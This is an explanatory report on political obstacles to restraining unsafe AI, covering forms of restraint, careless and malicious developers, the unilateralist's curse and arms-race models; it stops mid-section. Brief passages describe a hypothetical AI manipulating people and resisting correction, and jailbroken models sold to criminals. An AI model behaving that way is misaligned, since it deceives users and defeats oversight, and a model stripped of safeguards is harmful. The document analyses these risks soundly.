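# Political obstacles to restraining unsafe AI: competition, military use and people who want humans replaced

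## What restraint would require, and of whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. AI governance covers the rules and institutions that could make developers take care. Both fields face a political problem. Many researchers, company leaders and officials agree that nobody should build the most dangerous kinds of AI carelessly, but this agreement alone does not slow anyone down.

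Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or not building an AI system because of its dangers. Here, a system is unsafe unless its builders can show both that it will stay under human control and that it will not enable mass harm. This definition puts the burden of proof on the builders, so a system can be unsafe even if it never hurts anyone.

As of late 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, which plan and carry out the steps toward a goal on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI now also helps to build its own successors, since coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

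### Two dangers

One danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The other is misuse, in which people deliberately use a system to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish the two by who or what bears primary responsibility. A misused system may work exactly as its designers meant it to, while a misaligned one does harm despite their good intentions.

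*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field's proposals up to then, gives a simple example of misalignment. A machine built only to answer questions, with the goal of answering as many as possible as fast as possible, might try to manipulate people into asking it easy ones. That would be a nuisance in a weak system. The fear of losing control arises when the system is very capable, because extra computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. A powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal could therefore gather resources and resist correction without being hostile to anyone.

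People can misuse an AI system that has no fault. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Somebody would still have to make a substance and spread it to use it as a weapon, but a small change to the software removed a step that used to take expert chemists.

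Preventing misuse of AI and keeping control of it can require different remedies. Restricting criminals' access to a model does not help if its developers lose control of it, and a perfectly obedient model would help a user who wanted to poison people. Grey and Segerie add that some conditions, including races between developers, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate, make every kind of AI risk worse. Restraint is meant to change those conditions.

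### Forms of restraint

Restraint can take at least five forms. They run here from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who must agree | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline: a published statement of good practice with no legal penalty | Only the body that publishes it | Usually nobody | Criticism at most |
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise by a named developer that no authority can enforce | The developer | Journalists, researchers and rivals, working from what the developer discloses | Embarrassment |
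| Safety framework: a company's written policy on the tests and safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable | The company's management | Its own staff, and any outside testers it invites | Reputation, and perhaps some employees; management can also rewrite the policy |
| National law | A legislature and a government | Regulators and courts | Fines, bans or prison, as far as the country's jurisdiction reaches |
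| International agreement | Every state able to build the technology | Inspectors, or the states' own intelligence services | Sanctions, or the other parties dropping their limits too |

The order is rough, because a treaty without inspections may bind a developer less than a domestic statute with a well-staffed regulator, and a legislature can make a company's safety framework much stronger by requiring the company to follow it. Still, the stronger forms generally give outsiders the power to check and punish, but more parties have to agree to them first. A company can adopt a framework at a board meeting, and the leading companies could make their promises at the White House without waiting for Congress. A treaty needs the consent of governments that may distrust each other on everything else.

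Sotala and Yampolskiy collected several designs for the stronger forms of restraint. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a law under which a federal board would review research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily ban any line of research that a panel of experts found to give a "reasonable level of concern". Both designs depend on an inspector being able to tell dangerous research from the rest. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that this was possible, since attempts to draw a line between ordinary AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks) had failed.

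There was also a dispute about whether cheating could be detected. The economist James Miller and others argued that AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs a large infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that cutting-edge research tends to need heavy investment, which even modest surveillance might detect. They also cited the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that chip factories were a good target for regulation because they were few and expensive. Developments since then mostly support the view that cheating can be detected, because training a frontier model now takes very large data centres. Their size helps inspectors find them, but is less help in working out what the computers inside are doing. Copying a finished model also takes far less equipment than training one.

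### Whom restraint has to reach

Persuading most developers is not enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that any proposal must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate why with an example of several research teams, each able to publish an AI system with biological skills that could speed up medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. If a single team thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, it can release the system even if all the others decide against it, so the least risk-averse team decides for everybody.

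Any of five groups might be that team, and each would need something different to make it hold back.

Careless developers mean no harm, but they have not understood the danger, do not believe in it, or have not built an organisation that can manage it. They lack knowledge in a broad sense, meaning good evidence about what their systems can do and competence in handling them. Believing in the danger would not be enough, because the organisations responsible for Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, two of the accidents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, knew that their technology was hazardous.

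Better evidence may make ill-intentioned developers and users more dangerous by showing them what works. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, because it wanted to bring about the end of the world. Explaining that the plan was dangerous could not have restrained such a group. Others have to deny it the means, such as capable models, expert help and materials.

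Companies under competitive pressure may understand the danger well and sincerely want to avoid it. But they are in a race, where the advantage of finishing first is large enough that each competitor accepts more risk than it would alone. For these companies to show restraint, their rivals' conduct has to change. A company that would gladly slow down along with everyone else may rationally refuse to do so by itself.

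States and their armed forces face a similar problem, with higher stakes and no court above them. Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race between countries: a rival may overtake, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the technology. A government that worries mainly about being overtaken will think restraint leaves it vulnerable. It would need to feel secure while holding back, and in practice that requires verification, a way to check from outside that the other side is keeping to the agreed limit.

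Finally, some people, such as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, an early example, think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. The usual warning does not persuade them because they can accept the outcome it describes. This disagreement is about values, and if argument does not change their values, the rest of society can only outvote them or stop them.

One person can belong to several of these groups. A company founder might be careless about some hazards, anxious about competitors and hopeful about a world run by machines. Hendrycks and colleagues, who sort catastrophic risks by source, have no separate category for people who want humans replaced, and put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use. That label seems slightly wrong for people who believe they are doing good. The difference also matters in practice, because such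 people may work openly and with respectable funding.

### The early argument

The case for restraint reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because products of all three might copy themselves, and because people could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected defensive shields and escape into space, and concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

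Joy based his hope on the precedent of biological weapons. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them, reasoning that they take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so inventing them would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. This precedent supports the claim that a state can decide it is safer without a weapon, but it has two weaknesses as a model for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some states still run biological weapons programmes despite the taboo. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an objection from the sociologist James Hughes, who pointed out that no country ever gave up peaceful biology such as vaccine research, while with AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous work.

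Joy's essay recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal to the United Nations that grew out of a scheme to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy thought the newer technologies would be even harder to control than nuclear weapons had been in 1945. Civilian and military nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. The newer technologies were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to enter private firms and look at trade secrets, and the firms would resist. Joy feared a race most of all, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it."

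The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, a ban on particular dangerous applications while general work continued. The two men therefore disagreed less about whether there was a danger than about how much restraint was realistic.

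Ten years later, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what could stop an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smarter than humans design still smarter machines, and so on. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called anything that keeps humans or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems a "defeater". Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are matters of will. People might not want to build the machines, or might use legal, financial or military means to prevent others from building them. Chalmers judged motivational defeaters the most likely to stop the process, but thought it far from obvious that any defeater would appear.

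Restraint is therefore the most plausible brake, but a doubtful one. Chalmers expected financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring safety constraints. He reported that during a visit to the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff discussed whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, since prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. One conversation at one academy is weak evidence of what a government will do, but it shows that some people in the military were already making the full argument against restraint well before any such machine was in sight.

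Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose survey appeared online in December 2014, turned these scattered worries into something like a list:

- A single nation that refuses to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits in one country might even encourage others to speed up.
- Developers who see rules as an annoyance may keep to the letter of the law and defeat its purpose.
- Interest groups will lobby to bend legislation their way.
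- The more developers there are, the more risks each may take, on the reasoning that somebody else will take them otherwise. This point came from Miller, who also thought that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to stop the winner.
- Public alarm may come too late. Goertzel and Pitt thought that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a feat that made the prospect obvious to everyone, and that full AGI might then arrive faster than diplomats could negotiate a treaty.

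Carl Shulman was more hopeful. He argued that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual, and that machines could serve as treaty inspectors, restricted to reporting violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulation, largely because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, though they admitted that the best approach remained unclear. They rejected relinquishment, and found no case of humanity permanently giving up a general, many-purpose technology. Defenders of relinquishment had cited China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They had also cited the bans on the pesticide DDT and on CFCs, but industry had substitutes for both.

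Most of this writing assumed developers who wanted a safe result. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, shifted attention to those who do not. The taxonomy sorts dangerous systems into eight pathways, according to whether they became dangerous before or after release and whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings or its own self-modification. Yampolskiy considers spontaneous machine rebellion, which is common in films, "probably the least likely" pathway, a judgement repeated in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of published AI risks, used the taxonomy as the starting framework for classifying causes.

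Yampolskiy ranked AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can build in every flaw that others produce by accident. This supports the claim about severity but gives no reason to think that malicious design is also common, and the paper offers no figures on how likely any pathway is. Its political conclusion that very little can be done to prevent such systems until deliberately creating them is a crime is easier to accept. But the governments writing that law also buy military weapons, and they would first have to define the offence. Yampolskiy recognised that it would be hard to distinguish a malevolent AI from a somewhat more effective weapon.

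## Why guidelines do not stop careless or ill-intentioned developers

A typical guideline for AI developers might recommend testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, and withholding it if the tests go badly. This advice is sensible, and a conscientious developer may well build safer systems by following it, but careless or ill-intentioned developers can ignore it.

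### From publication to penalty

A published guideline changes what people do only if developers adopt it and their staff follow it in daily work. Both steps depend on persuasion. If persuasion fails, somebody has to detect the breach and impose a penalty.

A guideline has no effect on developers who have never heard of it, such as small start-ups or hobbyists adapting downloaded models. This is the easiest failure to fix, because publicity and training can reach people who would welcome the advice. Even then, developers who learn that they should test for dangerous abilities may have nobody who knows how.

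A developer who knows the guideline but thinks the danger is imaginary either doesn't adopt it or adopts it in name only, without making anyone responsible for the work. More publicity for the guideline will not help, but better evidence of the danger might, though that evidence may arrive only after an accident.

Someone who means harm has no reason to adopt a guideline, so restraining them depends on detection and punishment. A purely self-interested developer will break a rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If skipping a month of tests is worth $1 million, and outsiders would notice one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter the developer. A guideline carries no legal penalty, so better detection adds little beyond embarrassment, which hardly matters unless the company is well known. A group that wants to kill large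 numbers of people is even harder to deter, because punishment comes after the deaths and its members may not fear it.

Detection is also difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

### Who signs, and how small risks add up

Developers choose whether to sign up to a guideline, so those who sign are mostly those who would have been careful anyway. This is especially true of demanding guidelines, which require little change from developers who already follow most of the recommendations and a great deal from those who do not. Careless developers may also sign a vague guideline, but mainly because it commits them to nothing.

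Selection effects can make guidelines look more effective than they are. If signatories have fewer accidents than other developers, the reason may only be that careful developers were more likely to sign. A fairer test would compare the same developers before and after signing.

It also matters because a single careless developer may be enough to cause harm. Suppose that n developers each break a safety rule with probability p in a given year, independently of one another. Each keeps the rule with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one breach is:

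1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 developers independently has a 2% chance of breaking a guideline in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33% a year, and about 98% over ten years. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, each developer would have to break the guideline less than once in about 390 years on average.

Guidelines reduce risk less when only careful developers follow them. If 18 of 20 developers are careful, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach each, and the other two are careless, with a 15% chance each, the average is about 2% and the chance of at least one breach in a year is 34%. If a guideline cut the risk from all 18 careful developers to zero, the chance of a breach would still be 28%. Halving the risk from each of the two careless developers instead would lower it to 22%.

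These figures are for breaches, which may not all cause serious harm. If only one breach in a hundred did, 20 developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a breach, would cause such harm with a probability of about 0.4% a year. The figures also assume that developers act independently, which may not be true. If the same commercial pressure leads many of them to cut corners in the same year, breaches will cluster, and more years will pass without any. For these 20 developers, the yearly chance of at least one breach could range from 2%, if they always broke the rule together, to 40%, if no two ever broke it in the same year.

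### The unilateralist's curse

Something similar can happen among developers who all mean well but disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, the group will take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic member decides whether the group takes the step.

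One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced it together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. A less contested example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

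In the model behind the curse, a project has a true value, which is negative if the project would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each developer estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer will then go ahead only if its error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten developers goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^10, or about 82%.

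Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. But the highest of ten estimates will usually be well above the average, and that estimate determines the outcome. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The 82% figure depends on the errors being independent and on how bad the project is. The table gives the chance that at least one developer goes ahead under different assumptions.

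| Number of developers | True value −1, independent errors | True value −1, half of each error's variance shared | True value −2, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 37% |

Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors probably overlap, and the figures that assume independent errors are probably too high. If every developer made the same estimate, the chance would stay at 16% however many there were. This would remove the unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues note, but nobody would be left to notice a mistake they all shared.

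The last column shows that the curse weakens when a project is plainly terrible. It is strongest when the harm is moderate compared with the uncertainty about it, as seems true of many decisions to release an AI model. Commercial interest can make the curse worse. If hope of profit raises every estimate by 0.5, at least one of ten developers will go ahead with the −1 project about 97% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

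Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways for developers who could each go ahead alone to become less willing to do so. They can pool their evidence before deciding. Alternatively, each can allow for the fact that its decision matters only if it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, this means that two developers should each go ahead only if their estimate of the project's value is above 0.54, and four developers only if it is above about 1. A third option is to vote. With five developers and a project whose true value is −1, a majority would approve it about 3% of the time, while the chance that at least one would go ahead alone is 58%.

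These remedies are all guidelines, and guidelines have sometimes worked. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where researchers broadly agreed on how the work should proceed. This is good evidence that a voluntary rule can restrain well-meaning members of one profession who will talk to each other, but little evidence about people outside such a profession. Deferring to national law does not fully solve the problem either, because the most optimistic government would then decide for everyone.

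Some writers think the unilateralist's curse is overstated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw that affects all kinds of agents, because rational agents would adjust for it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideal reasoners would adjust, but doubt that humans can do the calculation in practice. Another reply states the opposing case more bluntly in its title, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*.

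Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise what may be the critics' best example, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. The papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, but most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too much deference, which the unilateralist's curse helped to offset. The Ellsberg case seems a good reason not to demand consensus for everything. It is a weaker argument for releasing a system that might enable mass harm, because a mistaken release could be impossible to undo.

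The model also works in reverse. When a decision needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. An AI treaty that every capable state had to ratify would face this problem, because one government could block the agreement even though it takes only one developer to release a dangerous system.

### Evidence on careless developers

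The most thorough count of AGI developers is now six years old. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries. It used published material to classify each project's attitude to safety as "active" if the project had dedicated safety work, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue without such work, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken.

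Only 34 of the 72 AGI projects surveyed had published enough to show their attitude to safety. Of these, 18 were active, 12 were moderate and 4 were dismissive. So only a quarter of all the projects had visible safety work, though silence was much more common than open hostility. Two companies, Monad and Susaro, acknowledged the risks but dismissed them as implausible if AGI was built correctly.

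Purely academic AGI projects were no more likely than purely corporate ones to show concern for safety. Of the 42 corporate projects, 19 had an active or moderate attitude to safety, compared with 5 of the 13 academic ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a group of mostly academic projects that pursued AGI as an intellectual problem and disregarded safety. A guideline aimed at commercial greed would do little to make these projects more careful, though a university review board might.

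The survey is limited as evidence because it relied on public information and on searches mainly in English. It may have missed projects, and a team that says nothing about safety may still work on it. Labels such as "active" also don't measure the quality of the safety work. Most of the projects were small, with about five people or fewer working on 30 of them and roughly five to 15 on another 23, and few of these could have built a dangerous system in 2020. The survey is more useful for showing how hard projects are to detect. It found six that had existed in 2017 without being publicly visible then, and Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more might be invisible in 2020.

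The main evidence on more recent releases is the documentation that developers publish with their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, a document describing the model for its users. But only 376 (75.2%) had any fields specifically about safety, and developers often buried that information in general notes. Most of the models came with standard licences, often permissive ones, that set no rules on how people may use them.

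*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews what developers of open-weight models reported about their technical safeguards. Of the models reviewed, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on tampering tests, which check whether someone could undo a model's safeguards by training it further. This gap is striking because tampering is an obvious risk for a model that anyone can download and alter.

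A developer that publishes no test documentation may still have tested its model, and some popular models are probably too weak to enable mass harm. These reviews are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of reckless releases. Still, this report counts a system as unsafe unless its builders can show otherwise, and unreported tests give outsiders no evidence of safety.

Larger companies did little better on planning for extreme risks. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave to seven developers in summer 2025. None scored above a D, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero.

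### Evidence on people who want to do harm

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, is probably the best-known example of a group that wanted to kill people on a mass scale but lacked the skill. It had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths, and the nerve agent it released in Tokyo was impure. Technical difficulty seems to have kept the death toll far below what the cult wanted. The worry is that AI might remove some of that difficulty.

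The essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but few do so because the long training that gives them the skill also gives them a moral code. AI advice could give people the ability without the training. This is probably partly right, though the example of Aum's scientists suggests that a degree is not much of a safeguard. The time and effort that training takes may do more to prevent harm than the ethics it teaches.

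The best experiment so far found that AI helped novices less than many people feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

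Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). Participants with AI often received incorrect genetic sequences and recommendations for the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its members were more likely to have reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible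 range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit at most, and that hands-on skill was still a serious barrier. As of December 2026, those models are about eighteen months old, and better ones might avoid the mistakes that held participants back. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about teams like Aum's.

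Hands-on skill is much less of a barrier in hacking. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since a June warning from Western intelligence agencies, but that a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared. David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expected such a rise because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders.

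*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An AI agent running such software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it costs little to run at scale. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to breach the European Commission in October.

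The NCSC's account is reassuring in some ways, because none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. In an earlier summary, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The attacks are serious but fall far short of mass harm. Still, they show ill-intentioned people adopting AI within months of its becoming useful to them, and using software built for defence to attack.

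### How dangerous abilities spread

Careless or ill-intentioned developers do not have to build a powerful model if they can obtain someone else's. The simplest way is to use a model with open weights, which means its developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Open weights let researchers study the model and let small firms use it without depending on a large firm. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off those who abuse it, or recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

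Researchers told Axios in July 2026 that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). Underground markets had also begun to sell "jailbroken" models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. Criminals no longer had to get past a company's monitoring, because they could use these models without going through the company.

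Falling training costs are a slower route. Developers find more efficient methods and chips improve, so matching a given ability becomes cheaper each year. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds every year. A second developer could match it for about $110 million after two years and $12 million after four. If the cost fell tenfold each year instead, a match would cost $10 million after two years. The first developer cannot prevent this by keeping its work secret, because others can make many of the same discoveries.

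Theft is the least predictable route. A trained model is one or more files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any national lead in AI short-lived. An employee with access might do as much damage as a foreign intelligence service. The resold access that the NCSC described is a milder problem, because the company still runs the model and can cut off the reseller once it notices.

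Guidelines do little to block any of these routes. A developer might follow every recommendation and still have its model stolen, or a less careful rival might publish an equivalent one. In the arithmetic above, n includes everyone who can train, release or alter a dangerous model, so it grows as more people gain that ability.

### Can authorities watch the few who build first?

A good reply to these arguments is that the most capable systems still need enormous data centres, so only a few organisations can build them first, and an authority can find those organisations. Fitzgerald and colleagues found a similar concentration in 2020, when the largest AGI projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and suggested that policy might best focus on the large ones.

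Rules are less likely to be broken when fewer developers are able to break them. If only five developers can build a type of system, and each has a 2% yearly chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% a year, compared with 33% for 20 developers. Inspectors can visit five companies regularly, and courts can hold them to account. A cult or a criminal gang cannot secretly build a data centre that draws as much power as a city. The number of small and careless developers may therefore hardly affect the first appearance of a dangerous ability, and a law aimed at large data centres could restrain the developers able to produce it, which a guideline cannot do.

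But this protection lasts only until the ability spreads by the fastest route. Independent training by a small group might take several years, as in the illustration above. Open release is currently faster, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Theft could happen even before the first developer releases its system. It therefore seems reasonable to plan on a head start of only months for abilities that help people do harm.

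How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends partly on what their developers choose to release. The developers of the strongest open-weight models also need large data centres, so authorities can find them too. If these developers all agreed to hold back their most dangerous models, the lag would grow. But the unilateralist's curse applies here too, because a single refusal would undo the agreement.

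Even a head start of a few months can be useful if defenders spend it fixing the weaknesses that the new ability reveals. This is easier in software, where a company can distribute a fix overnight, than in biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop and deliver. Computing power still matters after a model is released, because someone who downloads it may have the hardware to run only a few copies, while a large company or a state can run many thousands.

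Concentrating AI development among a few developers probably protects better against losing control of AI than against misuse. The systems most likely to escape human control are the most capable ones, and a handful of well-known developers will build them first. These developers have read the guidelines and employ people who understand the dangers. But they also compete with each other, and a developer that pauses to take more care cannot count on the others to wait.

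## How competition makes caution costly

Researchers have built several mathematical models to estimate how much safety a company would give up to stop a rival from overtaking it. The models show which conditions make a race dangerous, but the percentages they produce depend heavily on their assumptions.

### The basic model

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

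A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have a high e without hating each other if they would lose a lot by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that e might be below 1 because the advantage of being first may be modest, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firms depend on.

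Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to choose a high s, but the follower can respond in two ways:

- It can let the leader win. Its expected payoff is then s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, with an expected payoff of almost s − D.

Undercutting is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e, or total safety if its lead is at least e, without making undercutting worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule.

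With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the highest safety level at which the leader can still expect to win is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. With e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. The follower then expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing, and slightly less from lowering its own safety enough to win.

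Both teams would gain from a binding agreement in the second case. If the follower could promise not to undercut the leader, the leader would choose total safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. Without a way to enforce the promise, the leader has to protect itself by taking more risk.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ makes the race safer because capability then matters more than skimping on safety. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and e = 1.

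| What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

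In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its position has only a moderate reason to cut corners, while two teams that know they are level have a strong one. But when e and μ are both low, sharing information about capability can be safer than keeping it private. With two teams and e and μ both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% if every team's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

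The result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) instead models a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead improves those odds a great deal. In this model, public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, sharing information mainly lets teams discover that they are far apart, so they compete less. Less decisive races seem closer to AI development, where luck and the choice of method also affect who gets ahead, so the original finding is a poor argument for secrecy.

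Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm. If the losers' systems can do harm too, the race generally becomes more dangerous, because teams that are behind cut more corners and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

### The prize and the shared hazard

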